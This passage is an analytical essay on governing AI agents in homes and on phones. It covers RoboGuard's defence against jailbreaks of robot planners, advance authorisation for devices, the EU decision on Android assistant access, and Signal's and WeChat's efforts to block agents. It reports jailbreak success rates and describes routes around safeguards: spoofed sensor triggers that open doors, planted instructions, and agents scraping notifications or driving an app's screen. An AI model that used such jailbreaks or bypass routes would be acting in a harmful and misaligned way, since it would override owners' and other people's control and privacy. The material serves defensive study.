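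A separate language model first receives a description of the robot, general rules such as not harming anyone, and the robot's current map of regions and objects. It never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot prompt it directly. It reasons through each rule and writes constraints, such as that the robot must never go to region 3, in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what may happen over time.

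Ordinary code then converts the constraints into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it step by step. If the plan ends in an acceptable state, the robot may follow it. Otherwise, the code replaces it with a plan that satisfies the constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed, but the proof does not cover whether the model wrote the right constraints.

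The experiment covered seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. Each task had ten wordings and ran in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The attacks were jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Both the planner and the guard used GPT-4o.

| Attack | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
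|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Jailbreak optimised against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreak adapted to RoboGuard, with full access to its internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The guard depends heavily on its model reasoning before it writes constraints. In the office environments, harmful plans succeeded 4.3% of the time with this reasoning, 12.8% without it, and 25.7% without it and with more random output. The failures came from missing or unsuitable constraints, for instance when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

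On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 optimised attacks and allowed all ten safe tasks. In one trial, the planner's instructions were to find a person and drive into them. The robot could start exploring because its map contained no people. When it detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

These results are impressive for the problem they address, but there were few real trials. If the trials were independent, the true attack success rate could be about 8% even though all 35 attacks failed. Similarly, RoboGuard could wrongly block a quarter of safe requests, which a household would quickly notice, even though all ten tasks were completed.

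Ravichandran and colleagues also acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and that temporal logic may be unsuitable when the robot's dynamics are critical. RoboGuard could forbid a route through a crowded room but would not calculate the braking distance, so a robot would need runtime assurance underneath. It would also need an authorisation check, because the tests covered only whether a plan was harmful, and bringing the owner's keys to the door may be safe even when the person asking has no permission to take them.

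### When a sensor starts the action

In the cases so far, somebody has made a request. Many home devices instead respond to a sensor, such as a valve that shuts when there is a leak. The owner may be asleep or on a plane and unable to confirm the action just before it happens. They therefore have to authorise it in advance, as a shopper can approve a purchase that goes through only if the price falls.

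An advance authorisation is only as good as its terms. It should name a condition that simple code can test, the one action it permits, limits on that action, an expiry date and a safe default, meaning what the device does when the condition is unclear or the authorisation has lapsed. Two examples:

| Term | Heater in an empty holiday flat | Front door during a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Two sensors read below 8°C for ten minutes | Smoke detectors in two rooms go off within a minute, and someone is at home |
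| Action | Heat the flat to 12°C to keep out damp | Unlock the door |
| Limits | 1 kW, at most six hours a day | Once per alarm, with a message to the owner |
| Expiry | End of March, with a daily renewal over the network | Six months, when the owner next tests the detectors |
| Safe default | The heater's own thermostat holds 5°C, so the pipes do not freeze | Locked from outside, but anyone inside can open it by hand |

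An agent could help the owner write these terms. Once the owner approves them, the heater or the hub should apply them without the agent. If a model decided whether a camera image "looks like a fire", a picture of a fire might be enough to open the door.

#### A false reading

If one of the heater's sensors is next to a draughty window, it might read 4°C in a warm room. The other sensor gives a higher reading, so the heater isn't switched on. If both are wrong, the limits still restrict the heater to six hours a day at 1 kW. That uses 6 kWh, which costs about €1.80 a day at €0.30 per kWh, and the heater's thermal cut-out still works.

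Requiring two detectors to respond makes burnt toast less likely to unlock the front door, but it also makes the system slower to recognise a real fire. If each detector responds in time in 95% of fires, and they fail independently, at least one responds in time in 99.75% of fires, but both do in only 90.25%. The stricter condition is reasonable for the door only because people can leave without the automatic unlocking.

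False readings can also be deliberate. An agent that can start a detector's test alarm, or write a value that the hub treats as a reading, could open the door without sending an unlock command. Complete mediation must cover this route. The hub should accept readings only from named sensors that can authenticate themselves, ignore test alarms, and treat the ability to set off a trigger as the ability to perform the action it causes.

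#### A lost connection

If the owner withdraws his approval while the flat is offline, the withdrawal cannot reach the heater, but the daily renewal limits the delay to 24 hours. A shorter renewal period would make withdrawals take effect sooner, but more ordinary outages would switch the heater to its default setting. That does little harm here, because the thermostat continues to protect the pipes. A default of "off" could flood the flat after a hard frost, although it would look more cautious.

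When a sensor stops reporting, the hub must not assume its last reading still holds. If a smoke detector's battery goes flat, the hub should tell the owner that the detector is no longer monitoring for smoke. Commands also need an expiry time. If the hub sends an "unlock" command to let the fire brigade in, but an outage delays it by three hours, the lock should discard it. The fire brigade will have left by then, and the door would stay unlocked overnight.

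#### An emergency in which waiting does harm

Asking the owner first is safer only if waiting is harmless. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, W the cost of waiting in a real emergency and A the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better when pW > (1 − p)A, which means when

p > A / (A + W)

The figures below are invented, and money is a poor measure of a life, but they show how far the threshold moves:

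| Action | Cost of acting on a false alarm | Cost of waiting in a real emergency | Act at once if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the water valve after a leak alarm | €20 | €2,000 | 1% |
| Unlock the door of an empty house after a smoke alarm | €1,500 | €500, because firefighters break the door | 75% |
| Unlock it when someone inside cannot reach the door | €1,500 | €1,000,000 | 0.15% |

The agent should close the valve on almost any alarm and tell the owner afterwards, since the owner can reopen it. The door should stay shut when the house is empty and open readily when somebody may be trapped, which is why the terms above include a person being at home. Requiring two detectors is too strict for a resident who cannot get to the door, so that household should accept one detector and a few false alarms.

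A countdown is a middle option between asking the owner for permission and acting without it. The device announces what it is about to do and gives the owner a chance to cancel. Nassi and colleagues recommend countdowns as a last resort against attacks, but left them out of their risk estimates because they put the burden on the user. If the owner is asleep, a countdown only delays the action. Countdowns suit actions where waiting half a minute does no harm and the owner has agreed beforehand that silence will count as consent.

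Other protections can also interfere in an emergency. After too many wrong PINs, a Matter lock temporarily ignores attempts to unlock it, and the fire rule's remote command could arrive during that time. The inside handle has to work even then. In an emergency the owner didn't foresee, the device has no terms to apply and can only use its default, so he should choose that default with unforeseen emergencies in mind.

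## Who may grant or refuse an agent access

An authorisation has to come from someone entitled to give it. The owner of a heater is entitled to decide how an agent may use it, but it is less clear who can decide this for a group chat. The user owns the phone, other people wrote most of the messages, a company runs the messaging service, and Google or Apple controls the operating system. In the European Union, regulators have also begun to decide which agents an operating system must allow. Any of these parties may object to something the user has clearly chosen.

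### Four claims to decide

The user's claim is that the phone and the message are his. He could read the chat aloud to a friend and dictate a reply without asking the messaging company. An agent does much the same job, and it may be the only practical way to read and answer messages for someone who cannot easily see or touch a screen. But a consent screen is poor evidence of what he has decided, because the studies of permission prompts found that people often approve actions they do not want. He also cannot consent for Ana, whose messages the agent reads too.

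The app's developer has made promises to Ana as well as to him. Signal promises that only the people in a conversation can read it. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, argues in The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* that encryption no longer protects privacy if an agent reads the messages after the phone has decrypted them. ACT, a trade association for app developers, raised a similar concern that an early draft of the EU's rules would let other apps reach the data a health tracker stores on the phone. Developers also have commercial reasons to refuse agents access. Someone who orders dinner through an agent sees fewer adverts, and a company with its own assistant gains by shutting out rival assistants. Developers can use the same technical block to protect privacy or their business, so outsiders cannot easily tell why they are using it.

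Google and Apple control most of the enforcement points on a phone. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who lead Android's security team at Google, argue for letting these companies decide which agents get access. They say the platform maker and the phone makers have the best information about threats and are directly accountable to users. But Google also has Gemini to promote, which gives it a reason to find rival agents unsafe.

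A public authority has no assistant to sell, and courts can review its decisions. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, welcomed the EU's intervention because it thinks Android users would otherwise have Gemini as their only system-level assistant. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objected that the draft rules would regulate Google like a public utility and weaken the incentive to innovate. For security, the bigger problem seems to be that the authority acts slowly. An attacker can reword a planted message in a minute, but the EU took six months to reach its decision and gave Google another year to carry it out.

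These claims conflict less than they seem to. Only the user can decide to send Ana the message "Home at 7.15". The developer, the platform maker and the authority can refuse the agent access or set conditions for it, and the dispute is over which of their refusals the user may override.

### The Commission's decision on Android

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that places special duties on very large platforms ("gatekeepers"). Article 6(7) requires Google to let other developers use the features that Android controls, free of charge and as effectively as Google's own services do. In a decision on 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified what this duty means for AI assistants. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026) describes the decision as legally binding and open to review by the courts. This kind of procedure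 cannot lead to a fine, but the Commission could open a separate case if Google did not comply.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) lists 11 features that Google must open. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to obtain a certificate first.

| Purpose | Feature | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | No |
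| | Wake words, even with the screen off | No |
| Understanding the situation | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence, which suggests actions unprompted | Yes |
| | Ambient data, a live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and other sensors | No |
| Acting | Structured integration, such as AppFunctions | Yes |
| | Screen automation, such as Computer Control | Yes |
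| | System integration, such as changing settings | Yes |
| Using the phone's resources | Google's on-device models | No |
| | The assistant's own on-device models | No |
| | Running in the background | No |

Google may therefore ask for a certificate before an assistant acts through any of these features, but not before one only listens or watches. Structured integration includes Google's own apps. According to The Hacker News, a security news site that went through the measures paragraph by paragraph, a certified assistant will be able to read and write text messages in Google's Messages app, draft email in Gmail and place phone calls. A rival to Gemini could then handle the whole errand in the group chat.

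Google must offer all 11 features on Android phones from every maker, and it may not reserve them for assistants that hold a default role. Only the phone's current assistant can use Computer Control, so Google will presumably have to drop that condition. When Google adds a function to one of these features for Gemini, it must give rivals that function at the same time.

#### Consent

Users decide which assistants to install and which features each may use, and the Commission requires explicit consent. Google must not make the settings for rivals more cumbersome than necessary.

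Central access covers only data that both the app and the user have chosen to share, and structured integration covers only tasks that both have chosen to make available. This answers ACT's worry about the health tracker, at least for these two features. For screen automation, the European Commission mentions only the user's consent.

#### Certification

Google has to set up what the measures call a Qualified AI Assistant Programme. An assistant can apply to Google or to an independent certifier that Google has approved, and it must get an answer within four weeks. The Hacker News reports that the tests may cover whether the assistant:

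- asks the user again before sensitive or irreversible actions
- avoids disclosing data by accident
- meets basic standards of mobile app security
- has protection against attacks that would turn it against the user's wishes.

Google needs the Commission's agreement to test for anything else, and Gemini has to meet the same conditions.

These are sensible things to test, but a certificate only shows how an assistant behaved during the test. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that a certifier that used only attacks with fixed wording could pass an assistant that adaptive attacks would easily mislead. Companies also often replace the models behind their assistants, so a certificate would mean little unless it was renewed whenever the model changed.

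Even a perfect certificate would not authorise the message to Ana. It is another standing approval, given to an assistant for a class of features, and an assistant that holds one can still write to the stranger. The first test comes closest to checking the action itself, but it would still rely on the assistant to recognise which actions are sensitive.

#### Dates

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Google publishes draft terms for certification |
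| 1 May 2027 | Google publishes the final terms and begins accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 at the latest | The features arrive with Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 at the latest | Several assistants can listen for their own wake words at once, with Android 19 |

The European Commission added certification late. In April, its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) proposed equal access for all apps, including those that users install themselves. The Hacker News found no restricted features or certification programme in that draft, and most of the deadlines were seven months earlier than in the final decision. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing from the same period, recommended open access at the level of ordinary apps and certification for deep access to the system. The final decision is similar, but EPICENTER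 wanted certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whereas the Commission left Google to write the terms.

### Google's objections

On the day of the decision, Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* complained that the decision gave outside apps powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now carry out. This fairly describes the April draft but omits the certification the Commission had since added. Kleidermacher and Liderman's reply of 5 August is more careful. They welcome certification in principle but argue that the decision undermines it in three ways.

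#### The bypass

Google says the Commission requires it to let users bypass certification entirely, which would open screen automation to any app. The Hacker News reports that paragraph 135 of the measures does oblige Google to let users waive the certification requirement by consent, and that Google may not hide the option in Android's developer mode. The Commission's questions and answers do not mention this option. "Any app" needs a qualification, because each waiver covers one service on one device and the user has to give it.

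Kleidermacher and Liderman say such loopholes help scammers, who are practised at talking people through their phone's settings. They cite $442 billion in losses to scams in a year, but that figure covers scams of every kind, not only those that depended on permissions like these. Scammers can already persuade people to switch on an accessibility service, which needs no certificate. The waiver would give them a second way to get access, though perhaps a less dangerous one, because Computer Control confines an agent to permitted apps. Google has been trying to stop the misuse of accessibility services, but it would have to keep the waiver available.

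The waiver does protect users from Google's judgement by letting them overrule it. Without the waiver, users could do nothing if their preferred assistant failed a test that Google wrote. Of the four claims, the Commission has in effect ranked the user's above the platform maker's.

#### Ambient data

Google is not allowed to require certification for access to ambient data, and Kleidermacher and Liderman warn that any unvetted app could get continuous, hidden access to the microphone and the screen. They are right that apps would not need a certificate, but whether the access would be hidden is harder to assess. Users must consent under the same conditions that apply to Google's services, though The Hacker News notes that those conditions are light. Google's own services currently access the sensors with fewer prompts and privacy indicators than other companies' apps do.

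Google could partly solve this by showing clearer indicators for every assistant, including Gemini. Equal treatment allows it to be strict with rivals as long as it is at least as strict with itself. Google can also ask the Commission to add ambient data to the features that need a certificate, if it can show good cause. That seems worth doing, because an assistant that watches the screen can collect the group chat without calling the messaging app.

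#### Outside certifiers

The last complaint, that independent certifiers could admit assistants "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers", is overstated. Google writes the programme's terms, chooses the certifiers and can withdraw a certifier's approval. It can also suspend an assistant temporarily if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause severe and immediate harm. On The Hacker News's reading, however, Google cannot add conditions to an independent certificate or revoke one. Kleidermacher and Liderman want Google and the phone makers to keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation. Twelve outside experts signed their post, several of them from companies that test and certify products.

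*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a commentary on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, criticises the same arrangement from the other side, arguing that the Commission has given Google back the power to choose its competitors. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission had ruled that a gatekeeper may not decide which companies benefit, and that distrust of outsiders is no justification because nobody else can verify it. Google may now test whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and the commentary points out that a regulator could not measure anything in that phrase.

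Both criticisms have some force, since they concern different stages. Google has considerable control over granting an assistant access but much less over removing it, and removal matters more for security. An assistant may pass every test and later turn out to obey planted instructions. If Google had to prove deliberate misconduct before suspending it, the tests would have been little use. The measures reportedly refer to "practices" that harm users, and it could become important whether that term covers a flaw the developer never intended.

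### Siri AI in the European Union

In June 2026, before any order, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that the rebuilt Siri would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that autumn's software, though Mac and Vision Pro users there would get it. Apple says the DMA would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device" and let that system act without the user's continuing control. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* reports that Apple had proposed introducing a "Trusted System Agent" over 18 months, an intermediary through which other assistants could use the same capabilities as Siri. Apple says the Commission accepted none of its proposals.

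The Commission gives a different account. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met essential EU standards of privacy and security. According to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access*, the Commission also says that Apple asked for a blanket exemption and was refused.

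Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because Apple has not published the technical details of its proposal. Depending on those details, an intermediary could be an excellent place to check each action, or it could give rivals a slower and weaker version of Siri's access. Apple's description of the law does not fit the Android decision very well, since that decision allows certification for every feature that lets an assistant act. But Apple made its statement five weeks before the decision, when only the April draft was public, and the waiver and the uncertified sensor access give some support to its description.

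For now, an iPhone owner in the EU cannot have Siri AI text Ana, and an Android owner can use Gemini but not a rival with the same access. In Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), John Gruber doubts that opening Android will change much. He thinks Google will most likely build the access and no major assistant will use it, because it will exist only on Android in the EU. He points out that Apple opened iOS in the EU to other companies' browser engines and nobody has released one. He also fears that assistants will send private data to their makers' servers if they do use the access. He is wrong to claim that Google may apply no checks or oversight, because he overlooks the certification programme.

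### Signal's countermeasures

The app developer Signal wants to refuse agents access to its app, but on most systems it has no proper way to do so. Infosecurity Magazine describes a set of workarounds that Signal announced on 20 November 2026.

| System | What Signal does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Android | Turns on its screen security setting when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen | Detection is unreliable on many makers' phones; the user can turn the setting off |
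| iOS 27 | Blocks screenshots and offers a setting called "Block Siri AI" | Covers Apple's assistant by name |
| macOS 27 | Advises users to add Signal to Siri's list of excluded apps | Signal has found no dependable way to stop screenshots |

An agent blocked from taking screenshots may still read data stored on the device or, as Muse did, take the text from notifications.

Signal has therefore asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for a documented opt-out that would let an app exclude AI systems from its screen, files and notifications without breaking the app's other functions. It also wants them to document how their agents handle data, because Signal's developers had to use forensic analysis to find out how Android and iOS let AI reach an app. Signal said Google and Apple were engaging with it.

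The strongest case for such an opt-out is that it protects the other people in a chat. The user can weigh the risk to his own privacy, but the others cannot see that an assistant is reading what they write. Signal has never been able to stop a recipient from showing messages to someone else, but an agent makes this much easier to do without noticing, because one choice during setup may expose every conversation on the phone.

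#### The cost to users who want help

An opt-out that nobody can override would take the agent away from people who have good reasons to use it. Someone with a tremor may rely on an assistant to type, and someone with poor eyesight may want a long group chat summarised before listening to it. Signal's Android setting allows for this because users can turn it off.

Screen readers complicate the design because they use the same accessibility interface through which Muse opened Signal on a Mac. If the operating system blocked that interface for an app, blind users could no longer use the app. To block only AI agents, it would need a way to distinguish them from screen readers, and that distinction is becoming less clear. A program that uses a model to describe the screen to a blind person, for example, is both an accessibility tool and an AI system. Google's Advanced Protection relies on whether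 an app is labelled as an accessibility tool, which gives agent developers a reason to seek that label.

The opt-out could instead restrict what a program does with the screen's contents, since reading a message aloud on the phone exposes Ana much less than sending it to a company's servers. Most screen readers would work as before, but the operating system would have to limit the program's network access, and a disabled user whose assistant runs in the cloud would still lose its help.

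### The Doubao phone

Apps can refuse an agent even when the operating system allows it, as a dispute in China showed. In December 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of a phone agent based on its chatbot Doubao, on a ZTE handset. The agent operated other apps through their screens. According to press reports at the time, users had trouble logging in to WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, after using the agent. Other large apps also obstructed the agent. Within days, ByteDance stopped the agent from operating WeChat. It then restricted the agent in banking and payment apps and in some games.

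Here the users had chosen the agent and the phone maker had given it deep access, but the companies behind the apps still blocked it. They could do so because they control the users' accounts, and their servers can refuse to serve a user whose taps look automated, whatever the phone permits. A bank has an obvious reason to do this, since automated taps are also a sign of fraud. WeChat's motive is harder to judge, because it also has a real fraud problem, but its owner, Tencent, competes with ByteDance in AI assistants.

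Chinese industry associations have published standards for double authorisation, under which an agent needs the consent of both the user and the target app. These standards are voluntary under Chinese law, unlike mandatory national standards, so by themselves they do not oblige ByteDance to ask WeChat for consent. China's Personal Information Protection Law is binding, but it concerns the consent of the people whose data a company handles and does not give an app the right to refuse an agent access.

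Double authorisation protects users from agents they approved carelessly, and it takes some account of the promises an app has made to others. It also lets every app refuse an agent without giving a reason. In a country where one app carries most private messages, that app's owner could decide which phone agents are worth buying.

### The user agrees and the messaging app refuses

Suppose it is late 2027, and the user has a certified assistant on an Android phone in the EU. He asks it to read the group chat and tell Ana when he will be home, and he consents to both steps. The messaging app's developer wants no agents in its app. It offers no functions to them and marks its conversations as sensitive. The result depends on whose claim prevails:

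| Who has the last word | Can the agent read the chat? | Can it text Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Yes | Yes |
| The app's developer | No | No |
| The platform maker | If it keeps the app on its list | If it keeps the app on its list |
| The Commission's decision, by function call | No | No |
| The Commission's decision, by screen automation | Not where the app hides the conversation | Yes, unless Google has built a way for apps to refuse |

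Under the Commission's decision, a developer can decline to offer agents a "Send Message" function, but an agent may still be able to send messages by tapping Send in the app. The Hacker News reports that Google must let apps hide sensitive views from a controlling agent. Google is also allowed, but not required, to let apps block automation of some of their parts. To be sure of keeping agents out, a developer would have to detect automated taps and refuse the account access, as happened in China.

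The two steps should be treated differently. Sending "Home at 7.15" tells Ana only what the user has chosen to tell her, and he already writes to her, so the refusal protects no interest of hers. The developer may reasonably worry about spam, but it can limit how fast an agent sends messages or ask the user to press Send. An outright refusal takes away the user's choice and does little for anyone else, so his consent should prevail over the developer's refusal.

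Reading is different because the chat contains other people's words. If the assistant sends the whole conversation to a company's servers, the developer's refusal should be the default, because it protects people who have had no say. The user could lift the refusal for one chat after being told clearly where the messages will go, and a person who depends on the assistant should be able to lift it permanently. This leaves Ana with less protection than Signal wants for her, but she had no guarantee against a careless recipient before, and a refusal that users could not lift would exclude some disabled users from conversations that everybody else can join.

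A developer might also refuse every assistant except one. Gruber reads the decision as forbidding this and requiring an app that opens its content to Gemini to open it to certified rivals too. A refusal based on Ana's privacy should apply to every assistant that handles her messages the same way, so privacy cannot justify admitting Gemini and refusing a rival that does so. The developer could justify an exception for an assistant that keeps her messages on the phone, because someone else could test whether it does.
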